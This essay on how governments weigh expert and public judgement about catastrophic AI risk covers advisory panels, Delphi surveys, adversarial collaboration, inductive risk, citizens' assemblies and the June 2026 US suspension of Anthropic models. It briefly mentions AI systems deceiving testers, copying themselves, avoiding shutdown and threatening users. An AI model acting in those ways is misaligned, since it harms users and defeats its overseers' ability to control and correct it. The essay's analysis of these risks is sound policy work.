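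The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel with a narrower job. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts, who must have scientific or technical expertise in AI. They must also be independent of every company that provides AI systems, so the UN panel's members from Google DeepMind and Meta could not serve. The experts' declarations of interests are public. They advise the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and can send it a formal alert about a model they think is dangerous. An alert can lead to an investigation, so these experts have more direct influence than the UN's. But the requirement for AI expertise may exclude economists who study regulation or international trade.

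British ministers can get advice from the AI Security Institute, a part of the science ministry that runs its own tests on models. Its staff are government employees, so they can work with confidential material, but they answer to the ministers they advise. In the United States, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to the Washington Examiner. The force does more than advise. Reuters reported in December that it had given six AI companies a deadline for hiring outside auditors. An intelligence chief will probably hear early about foreign rivals and planned attacks, but has less reason to ask how a delay would hurt patients or small companies.

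### How do these bodies record disagreement?

The UN panel is supposed to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Its preliminary report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The report doesn't show who dissented or on what, so a reader can't tell whether 25 or 39 members accept the warning that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems.

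In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel has smoothed over its disagreements. They want it to explain how it reaches decisions when members disagree and what happens to minority views. They also want it to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database. Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, so the criticism isn't hostility to having a panel at all. In the panel's defence, its members had only about three months between their first meeting and the report. They did list questions that the evidence can't yet answer, but that list doesn't show where the members disagree.

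The Safety Report's 2024 rules, written for the first edition, are more explicit. The chair tries to reach agreement with the advisory panel and decides if that fails. Panel members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. This right is useful, but governments nominated the panel members, so a footnote might contain a scientific objection or a government's preference, and readers would find it hard to tell which. The writers, who know the evidence best, have no similar right under the rules.

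### The Delphi method

Experts who meet in a room may defer to the most famous person there. The Delphi method tries to prevent this by keeping them apart. Each expert answers the same questions and gives reasons. The organisers then send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts may revise their answers. After two or three rounds, differences that came from misreading a question should have disappeared, and those that remain are more likely to be real disagreements.

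The largest recent use of the method on AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. About 79 per cent came from Europe or North America, and 214 finished all three rounds.

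The experts considered 24 risks, from fraud to loss of control, but rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that they take practical and cost-effective ones. These were the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for four of the most severe risks:

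| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Racing between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With no new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. These figures are far higher than the extinction forecasts discussed earlier, mostly because a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005 without threatening civilisation. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. A minister also can't add the 24 probabilities together, because one disaster could fall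 under several headings.

The experts agreed most about who should act, giving the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. They agreed much less about how likely the worst outcomes were, even after three rounds. When each expert chose their three greatest worries, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists.

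The organisers describe the experts as AI risk specialists, not forecasters with a tested record, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The experts also overlap with the advisory bodies. Six of the Safety Report's writers and one member of the UN panel helped write the study, and many of the people who wrote it also took part as experts. The study didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so experts may have pictured quite different policies when they estimated the effect of "practical" ones. The drop from 21.5 to 12 per cent therefore doesn't estimate what an approval law would achieve.

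Delphi also has a more general weakness, which is that advisers may move towards the group without being persuaded. Suppose four advisers put a risk at 2 per cent and a fifth puts it at 20. If the fifth has noticed something the others missed, they can learn about it from the written reasons. But the fifth may also come down to 5 per cent merely because it is uncomfortable to stand so far apart. The average then falls from 5.6 to 2.6 per cent, and the group looks more united although nobody has learned anything. Organisers can guard against this by publishing the first-round answers alongside the final ones and asking people who moved to explain why.

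### Weighting advisers by tested accuracy

A simple average of advisers' estimates gives a careless adviser as much influence as a careful one. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to correct this in the 1980s and 1990s. Scientists have used it to advise on nuclear safety and on the volcano on Montserrat.

The organisers first ask the experts test questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each question, the experts give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer. Over 20 questions, a good judge's ranges should contain the answer about 18 times. Someone whose ranges contain it only nine times is badly overconfident. Narrow ranges score better than wide ones that are equally reliable, because anyone can capture the answer with a wide enough range. The scores then determine how much each expert's opinion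 counts on the questions the organisers want answered.

Suppose three advisers estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attack on power grids will do $1 trillion of damage, and the test gives them these weights:

| Adviser | Estimate | Equal weight | Weight after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| B | 4% | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| C | 25% | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | | **10%** | **4.3%** |

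Suppose a law costing $40 billion would halve this risk. The reduction is worth $50 billion with equal weights, so the law passes a cost-benefit test, but only $21.5 billion with the tested weights, so it fails. If C had scored best and A worst, the average would have been 16.3 per cent and the law would have passed easily.

The weights can matter so much that the test has to be good. On a test of only ten questions, an adviser whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth 60 per cent of the time will still get eight or more right about one time in six. The choice of questions also matters. Questions about the next models' test scores would probably favour AI researchers, while questions about how quickly hospitals buy software might favour economists.

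The method suits questions that resemble the test, such as how many serious cyberattacks will involve AI next year. It is much weaker for estimating the risk of extinction, because the 2022 tournament gave no reason to think that forecasters with good short-term records are more reliable about long-term risks.

### Adversarial collaboration

When two advisers disagree, a government can ask them to work out together why they disagree, instead of averaging their views. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on what evidence would change their minds and then look for it. They try to find a crux, a question whose answer would substantially change at least one opponent's view.

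In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about an existential catastrophe from AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The exercise counted both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers as existential catastrophes. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the exercise, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

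The worried group and the sceptics hardly converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Some of this change had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

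They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers could narrow the disagreement. One of the best was whether the testing organisation now called METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

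The answer to a question can change both advisers' estimates and still leave them far apart. In an invented example, one adviser puts the risk at 25 per cent, and would raise it to 28 if AI passed METR's test and lower it to 22 if it didn't. The other puts the risk at 1 per cent, and would raise it to 4 if AI passed and lower it to about 0.7 if it didn't. The gap between them, now 24 points, would stay the same if AI passed and shrink to about 21 if it didn't.

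The two groups seemed to disagree about more basic things. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after a more intelligent species arrived. Much of their disagreement was about how soon things might go wrong, and their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. Over that period, the median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance, and the median worried participant 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery.

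The failure to converge may matter less to a government than it seems, because people who will never agree on a probability can sometimes agree on a law. Several sceptics considered their own low estimates alarmingly high, and one thought a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. But the project had only 22 participants, and the worried ones were suggested by staff at its funder and others in the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a serious danger. Other worried experts might have been easier or harder to persuade.

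### Do advisers disagree about facts or values?

A minister can save time by identifying the kind of disagreement she faces. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to do this for a whole public debate. They used AI models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers and executives have appeared. The models broke each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones that the argument needed, then compared optimists with pessimists and classified the points on which each pair disagreed.

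| Debate | Present facts | Forecasts | Cause and effect | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 19% | 26% | 40% | 11% |
| Jobs | 8% | 48% | 38% | 7% |
| AI and human relationships | 7% | 11% | 42% | 33% |

Most of the remaining disagreements were over definitions. Optimists and pessimists about extinction rarely disputed what AI can do today or whether extinction would be bad. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the danger is overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks advanced AI can't be controlled. They differed over whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

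How to handle a dispute between advisers depends on what they disagree about. Research can help with a dispute about cause and effect, for instance by testing whether a training method removes a dangerous tendency. A dispute about a forecast may shrink as results come in, and advisers who use a word differently can agree on a definition. These methods don't help with a dispute about values, such as how much a human friendship is worth compared with an artificial one.

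Values may matter more to policy on the risks in the first two rows than their small share suggests, because podcast guests mostly argue about whether AI is dangerous. If the host had asked whether to delay a cancer drug for a year to reduce a small risk of catastrophe, values would probably have come up more often. Speakers also tend to leave their values unstated, and the models had to infer more than 40 per cent of the value premises in the study. Koçak and colleagues answer that the adversarial collaboration gave people months to bring up hidden values and also found disagreement mainly about causes and forecasts. That supports their result, but the collaboration was also about the size of the risk rather than what to give up to reduce it.

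### Is consensus worth having?

Officials find a single agreed statement much easier to act on than a list of opinions. An agreed method for testing models is also easier for a regulator to defend in court than a disputed one, which a company can attack by quoting the dissenters. Publishing every disagreement can also make a fringe view look respectable, or give a government reluctant to act a reason to wait.

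But a summary of what most advisers think can leave out an important warning. Suppose 36 members of a 40-person panel put a risk at 1 per cent and the other four put it at 20 per cent. The median is 1 per cent, and the panel could truthfully report that most members consider the risk low. If the four are the only members who have studied biological weapons, knowing that matters more to the minister than knowing the median. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a range for future sea-level rise that left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, because too little research had been published to quantify them, and readers who looked only at the range missed one of the main reasons for concern.

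Advisers could report the agreed finding first and the dissent directly below it, with the number of dissenters, their fields and the evidence that would change their minds. From two such lines, a minister could tell whether a lone objector has relevant expertise or is just contrary. The advisers would need to write down their views before discussing them, because people who have compromised on a text may no longer admit how much they disagreed.

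In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI needs more consensus and that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS should organise it. He thinks the Safety Report, to which he contributes, summarises evidence well but isn't designed to bring researchers to agreement. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, so it could reach far more of the field than a panel of 40. He suggests starting with a year-round working group, a category for policy papers, and public debates with surveys of the participants before and after.

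He answers two objections. Some people say a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and he replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on it. Others think AI researchers are too divided to agree on anything. He replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure things. He also concedes that the search for consensus can push extreme outcomes out of view, and that AI experts disagree most about those outcomes. Many NeurIPS participants and some of its leaders come from the AI industry, which also provides much of the conference's funding. He believes rules like those for reviewing papers can deal with these conflicts of interest, but far more money is at stake in a national law than in a conference paper.

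A more serious objection is that the plan would entrench one discipline. Bommasani points out that NeurIPS includes neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and statisticians, but few of its participants study regulation, war or trade. Field's survey suggested that they are not necessarily experts on AI risk either. If such a group announced a scientific consensus on AI policy, legislators could easily mistake it for the view of everyone with relevant knowledge.

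The objection is weaker for the first of the two subjects he would begin with, how to tell whether a test of an AI model is reliable, because AI researchers know more about that than anyone else. His second subject is where to set the threshold above which a law applies, such as 10²⁶ operations in training. AI researchers can estimate how well computing power predicts dangerous abilities. But the best threshold also depends on whether companies would stop just below it, how much it would cost small developers, and whether a court would uphold it. NeurIPS would have to invite economists and lawyers to answer those questions.

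## How much weight should public and political judgement have?

Even if its advisers agreed on every finding, a government would still have to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be before a regulator blocks an AI model, because test results cannot determine that threshold.

### How much evidence is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so someone must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a factual claim inductive risk.

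Suppose two regulators read the same file and agree that a model has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. One blocks any model with a chance of 1 per cent or more, and the other waits for 10 per cent. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, *H* the harm from releasing a model that causes one, and *B* the loss from blocking a model that would have been safe. Blocking is the better choice if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which means that *p* must exceed

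*B* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

The regulator with the 1 per cent threshold treats a mistaken release as 99 times as bad as a mistaken block, while the one with the 10 per cent threshold treats it as nine times as bad. They may agree on every fact about the model, in which case more research on it would not settle their disagreement. An economist could help by showing what the thresholds imply. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the first regulator acts as if blocking a safe model would lose about $100 billion, and the second as if it would lose $1.1 trillion. But the regulators could accept the same forecast of deaths and lost income and still disagree about how to weigh a patient who dies waiting for a drug against a person killed in an AI disaster.

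Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let others choose the threshold. This is good advice for an adviser's final number, but Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that scientists make similar choices long before they reach that number. Her main example was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Three groups of pathologists examined slides of the same rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours, because some growths were borderline. Counting the borderline growths as tumours lowers the risk that people will be exposed to a poison but raises the risk of needless regulation.

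People who test AI models have to make the same kind of choice. If 12 of a model's 1,000 answers are clearly deceptive and another 30 are doubtful, a tester could report a deception rate of 1.2 or 4.2 per cent. Reporting both would be better, but a large evaluation involves hundreds of such choices, too many to list in a readable report. In Douglas's view, values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may not take the place of evidence. A legislature could therefore tell testers in advance which mistake it fears more, so that they don't have to guess.

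### Consent, accountability and local knowledge

Nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe the way a patient can refuse to join a drug trial. Requiring everyone's consent would not work, because any one of eight billion people could then veto any technology. Blocking a model also exposes people, such as patients who would have benefited from it, to harm without their agreement. A vote by an elected legislature is a poor substitute for consent, but it is better than a decision by a committee that the people at risk had no part in choosing.

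Voters can remove a minister who takes a bad gamble, but not the chair of a scientific panel. British ministers weakened this accountability during the pandemic by saying they were "following the science". An adviser who recommends a single policy makes it easier for a minister to avoid responsibility this way.

People without scientific training sometimes know relevant facts that the experts lack. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government stopped farmers from selling their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks because they had relied on studies of clay soils, which hold caesium. In the peaty soil of the hills, the caesium kept passing into the plants the sheep ate. The last British restrictions ended in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that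 scientists had also ignored the farmers' knowledge of sheep. When scientists fenced in some sheep to test a mineral that absorbs caesium, the farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason.

Nurses who have worked through a hospital computer failure and engineers who have restarted a power grid have practical knowledge relevant to AI risk. They can say how much damage an attack would do and which safeguards people would ignore. Their experience doesn't help determine whether a model is deceiving its testers, and nobody has experience of an AI system permanently escaping human control.

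### Three ways to divide the work

Roger Pielke wanted advisers to give British ministers policy options, an idea he set out in *The Honest Broker* (2007). In his example, people in a building with a tornado approaching all want to survive, so they only need to know whether it will hit them. But more science won't settle an argument about abortion, he says, because the people arguing want different things. In disputes like this, Pielke thinks an adviser can openly argue for one policy or act as an honest broker, who widens the range of options and explains what each would probably do. He objects to advisers who push a policy while claiming only to report the science.

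An honest broker on AI would compare an approval law with incident reporting, stricter liability, releases in stages, and tests only for models that can provide dangerous information about biology. Pielke thinks a committee with varied members can do this better than one person. The committee would still have to leave out most options, and its choice of options could favour one policy. It is also unclear which of Pielke's two situations AI policy resembles. An AI risk specialist who expects a disaster soon will see it as like Pielke's tornado and consider a balanced list of options a waste of time, while someone who doubts the danger will see a dispute about values and economic interests.

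The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans worried that their field had gone too far in questioning experts. Sociologists had shown that scientists make mistakes and that farmers can know better, but hadn't explained why a government should listen to experts more than to anyone else. In a 2002 article, Collins and Evans proposed separating the technical part of a decision from the political part. Under their proposal, only people with relevant experience should take part in the technical discussion, whether or not they have qualifications. The Cumbrian farmers could take part, but an eminent physicist who knew nothing about sheep or soil could not. Everyone has an equal say in the political part, and the public may reject a policy even if the technical experts agree.

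They also describe people who can discuss a specialism fluently without being able to practise it. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, and when some of them compared his answers to technical questions with another physicist's, they couldn't reliably tell which were his. An economist who had spent two years with model testers might be similarly fluent and could catch misunderstandings between the two professions.

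This division works well for the question of whether a model can copy itself to another computer. It helps less with extinction, where nobody has relevant experience. Somebody also has to decide which questions are technical, and Sheila Jasanoff thinks the most important political choices are made at that stage. She criticised the Asilomar conference for defining the dangers of genetic engineering as a matter of laboratory safety, and she wants the public involved before the experts receive their instructions. In a 2003 essay she suggested asking how people have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how society will learn from the results. A panel told to estimate the chance that a model causes a catastrophe won't discuss whether a single company should control it, or whether anyone needs it.

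*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies Jasanoff's ideas to three texts about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments intervene, wants strict international control. The investor Marc Andreessen regards technology as the answer to every material problem and regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on harm to disadvantaged groups and wants communities to be able to refuse a system. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such visions narrow the range of policies people consider, but they examine only one text from each camp and don't trace any vision's influence through to a law. A narrow focus can also be correct, as a focus on strict control would be if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is right about the danger.

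A legislature could hold hearings on what an AI panel should investigate before appointing its members. The hearings might reveal that people care about something the experts hadn't planned to study. Involving the public early takes time, and officials have to settle on a question eventually, but the hearings would take only a few weeks.

### The case against public authority

Most voters know little about AI and have little reason to learn more. The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that ignorant voters wrong their fellow citizens as a jury wrongs a defendant it convicts without listening to the evidence. One reply is that voters' mistakes cancel out. If 1,001 people each have a 51 per cent chance of choosing correctly and decide independently, the majority will be right about 74 per cent of the time, and with 10,001 people, about 98 per cent. But voters who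 follow the same news make the same mistakes. And if each has a 49 per cent chance of being right, a larger electorate makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Voters can have a say in AI risk policy without judging technical claims. With medicines, for example, legislatures set the standard that drugs must meet and pay specialists to test them, and voters can object if the results seem too strict or too lax. This assumes that legislators can tell whether the specialists are doing their job, which is harder with AI because there are so few past outcomes to check.

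Companies can also manipulate public opinion. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries promoted biased research and told the public that there was too little evidence to act. AI companies have the money to do the same. Leaving decisions to experts would not stop such campaigns, because the earlier ones worked partly through scientists. The paper cites research in which a large majority of the computer science professors sampled had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies.

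Elections also favour politicians who deal with today's problems. A 2009 study by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Legislatures can partly counter this by giving a long-term task to an independent body, as many have done with central banks. That works for central banks because anyone can compare inflation with the target, but a body responsible for preventing AI catastrophes could fail for years without the public noticing.

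Future generations and foreigners can't vote in American elections, which limits what those elections can justify. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, yet their government may decide whether a company releases a model that endangers everybody. Expert panels don't represent people without a vote either, unless someone gives them that task. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations but can only advise and criticise public bodies. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060, and these groups gave more weight to the distant future than groups planning from the present. Foreigners can be represented more directly, because their own governments can negotiate for them.

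### What surveys show about the public and the experts

The American public is uneasy about AI. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 52 per cent felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9 per cent felt more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. The year before, 50 per cent had felt more concerned, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

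AI experts are much more hopeful than the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the two groups, mostly using surveys Pew carried out in 2024. The experts in those surveys had written for or presented at AI conferences, so most were AI researchers.

| View | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
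| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |

None of these questions concerns catastrophic risk. AI researchers have no special training in labour economics, so the public isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with them about jobs. The experts also earn their living from AI and are less likely than a clerk or a translator to lose work to it. The groups were much closer on regulation, with more than half of each telling Pew they worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much.

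In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions in August 2026 to find the source of the disagreement. The researchers included Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, the economists mentioned earlier. The public and the staff largely agreed about what AI can do now. But 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their present work by then, while only 5 per cent of American workers expected this of their own work.

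Among both the public and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. This suggests that the public would worry more about jobs if it came to share the staff's expectations of AI. The survey can't confirm this because it didn't follow anyone whose expectations changed. The staff see new models early, but their views may be biased, since people who expect little from AI rarely apply to work at Anthropic and the staff benefit if others believe in their product. Their forecast will be easy to check in 2030.

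LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15 per cent of the 51,993 Americans Anthropic surveyed in late 2025 trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Even independent experts were trusted by only 43 per cent. More than 70 per cent of respondents wanted the government to help regulate AI, as did 68 per cent of Republicans.

Surveys like these show legislators what people fear and whom they trust, but they provide almost no evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin about a widespread public fear that AI can't be controlled. Most people with this fear have not examined a model. As with nuclear power, they may also be objecting to a danger that somebody else chose for them. A person's forecast also doesn't determine which policy they want. Economists and the public, for example,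 expect similar progress in AI but differ over a government job guarantee.

The questions are also too general to set a threshold for an approval law. Someone who feels "more concerned than excited" might want a ban, a warning label or nothing. Pollsters could get more useful answers by asking people how long they would wait for a new cancer treatment to avoid a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and then asking about a 0.1 per cent chance to see whether the number affects their answers.

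### Citizens' assemblies

Survey respondents have a few seconds for each question. A citizens' assembly gives a smaller group, chosen largely by lot, several days to hear from experts, question them and agree on recommendations. Organisers usually adjust the draw so that members match the population in age, sex, region and education.

In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public to attend talks and discussions alongside the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They then asked for a global body to govern AI that would include citizens as well as experts and governments, and for help for workers whose jobs change. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government brought together 60 people over three weekends. The participants saw AI as a useful tool but wanted people to stay responsible for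 important decisions.

In 2023, Meta and Stanford University ran a much larger exercise, in which more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed online how AI chatbots should behave. The participants became somewhat more positive about AI. But Meta, which makes chatbots, chose the subject. Jasanoff's objection applies here, because people brought together to discuss how a chatbot should talk to its users won't be asked whether the company should build a more powerful one.

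These assemblies show that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly and reach some agreement, as the residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did with genetic engineering in 1976. But none of them had to choose between a stated risk and a stated delay, so they don't show what the public would accept on catastrophic risk. Small panels can also miss entire groups. If one person in ten holds a certain view, a random panel of 11 has a 31 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it, compared with about 0.2 per cent for a panel of 60.

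The members' conclusions may also depend on which experts they hear. An organiser could test this by running two assemblies with different speakers, chosen by people who disagree about the danger. A legislature could have some confidence in a threshold for blocking a model if both assemblies settled on a similar one, but if their thresholds differed, the result would mostly reflect the choice of speakers.

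### The votes on data centres

Voters have had a direct say on the AI industry's data centres. In November 2026, communities in several US states voted on local measures to restrict them, and most approved the restrictions. Opponents of the data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

Residents have a strong claim to be heard on these subjects because they pay the bills, breathe the air, and know whether their wells run low in summer. The votes also show that people will act on a harm they can see. But the towns weren't a random sample of the country, because a measure gets onto the ballot only where enough people already care about the issue.

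The results don't reliably measure concern about catastrophic risk. A resident could oppose a data centre because of its noise without worrying about losing control of AI, and another could be very afraid of AI but welcome the tax revenue. The bans may not reduce the risk either, because a company that can't build in one town will probably build in another and train an equally capable model there.

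### Should regulation wait for better evidence?

Many politicians and researchers say that AI policy should be based on evidence. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced models, arguing that rules should rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposes new kinds of regulation until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 co-authors took the milder view that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal policy".

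The case for waiting is that a rule based on a mistaken theory does harm and may be hard to repeal. If a legislature acted on every plausible warning, it would have no way to choose between conflicting warnings, and companies with good lobbyists could supply warnings about their competitors.

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can prevent it from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, since the documents could be used against them in court. And researchers study what they can easily measure, so a high standard of evidence makes action more likely on familiar harms than on new ones.

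Casper and colleagues also compare recent statements about AI with a doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965 and an article against climate action from 1990. The statements sound very similar, which is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. But people also used much the same words to ask for more evidence about alarms that turned out to be false. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and nothing comparable exists for extinction from AI.

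Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, from government AI institutes to protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, and the United States had adopted one.

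By this reasoning, a law that requires incident reports needs less evidence than an approval law such as the MONITOR Act. Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the cost of process rules negligible, since a small developer could struggle with 15 sets of paperwork. Still, the two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. The 2024 article also called for model registration and incident reporting, but did not say what regulators should do about them. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group, including Arvind Narayanan, published a new version in *Science* arguing that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it.

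The remaining dispute is largely about inductive risk. By the formula given earlier, a legislator who won't act until a catastrophe is 90 per cent likely is treating a needless law as nine times as bad as the catastrophe, which hardly anyone believes. Most people who ask for more evidence probably think the danger is small, and they should say so, because others could then challenge the estimate. The evidence has changed since Newsom's veto. After the incidents of summer 2026, legislators can no longer dismiss loss of control as purely hypothetical, but they still have no direct evidence about harm on the scale of mass deaths.

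### The models withdrawn in June 2026

The US government had to make such a decision in June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. The order said that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to American technology, to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls covered foreign nationals both in the United States and abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports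 that the company thought the government might have misunderstood some security flaws in Fable 5. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received permission for a wider release on 8 July.

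The officials may have been right. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a highly critical article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But outsiders don't know which experts judged the flaws, whether those experts disagreed, how likely they thought an attack was, or whether anyone estimated how much the suspension would harm the models' users. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was relying on an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Khan had worked for the other party, though, and he also had no inside view of the decision.

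The administration finished its framework for reviewing models around the start of August and decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies invited to the White House agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the June order made the threshold and the testing process secret, but not the framework itself. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a request from groups on the left and the right to publish it. Most developers of open-source models had not seen it, which put them at a disadvantage against the large companies.

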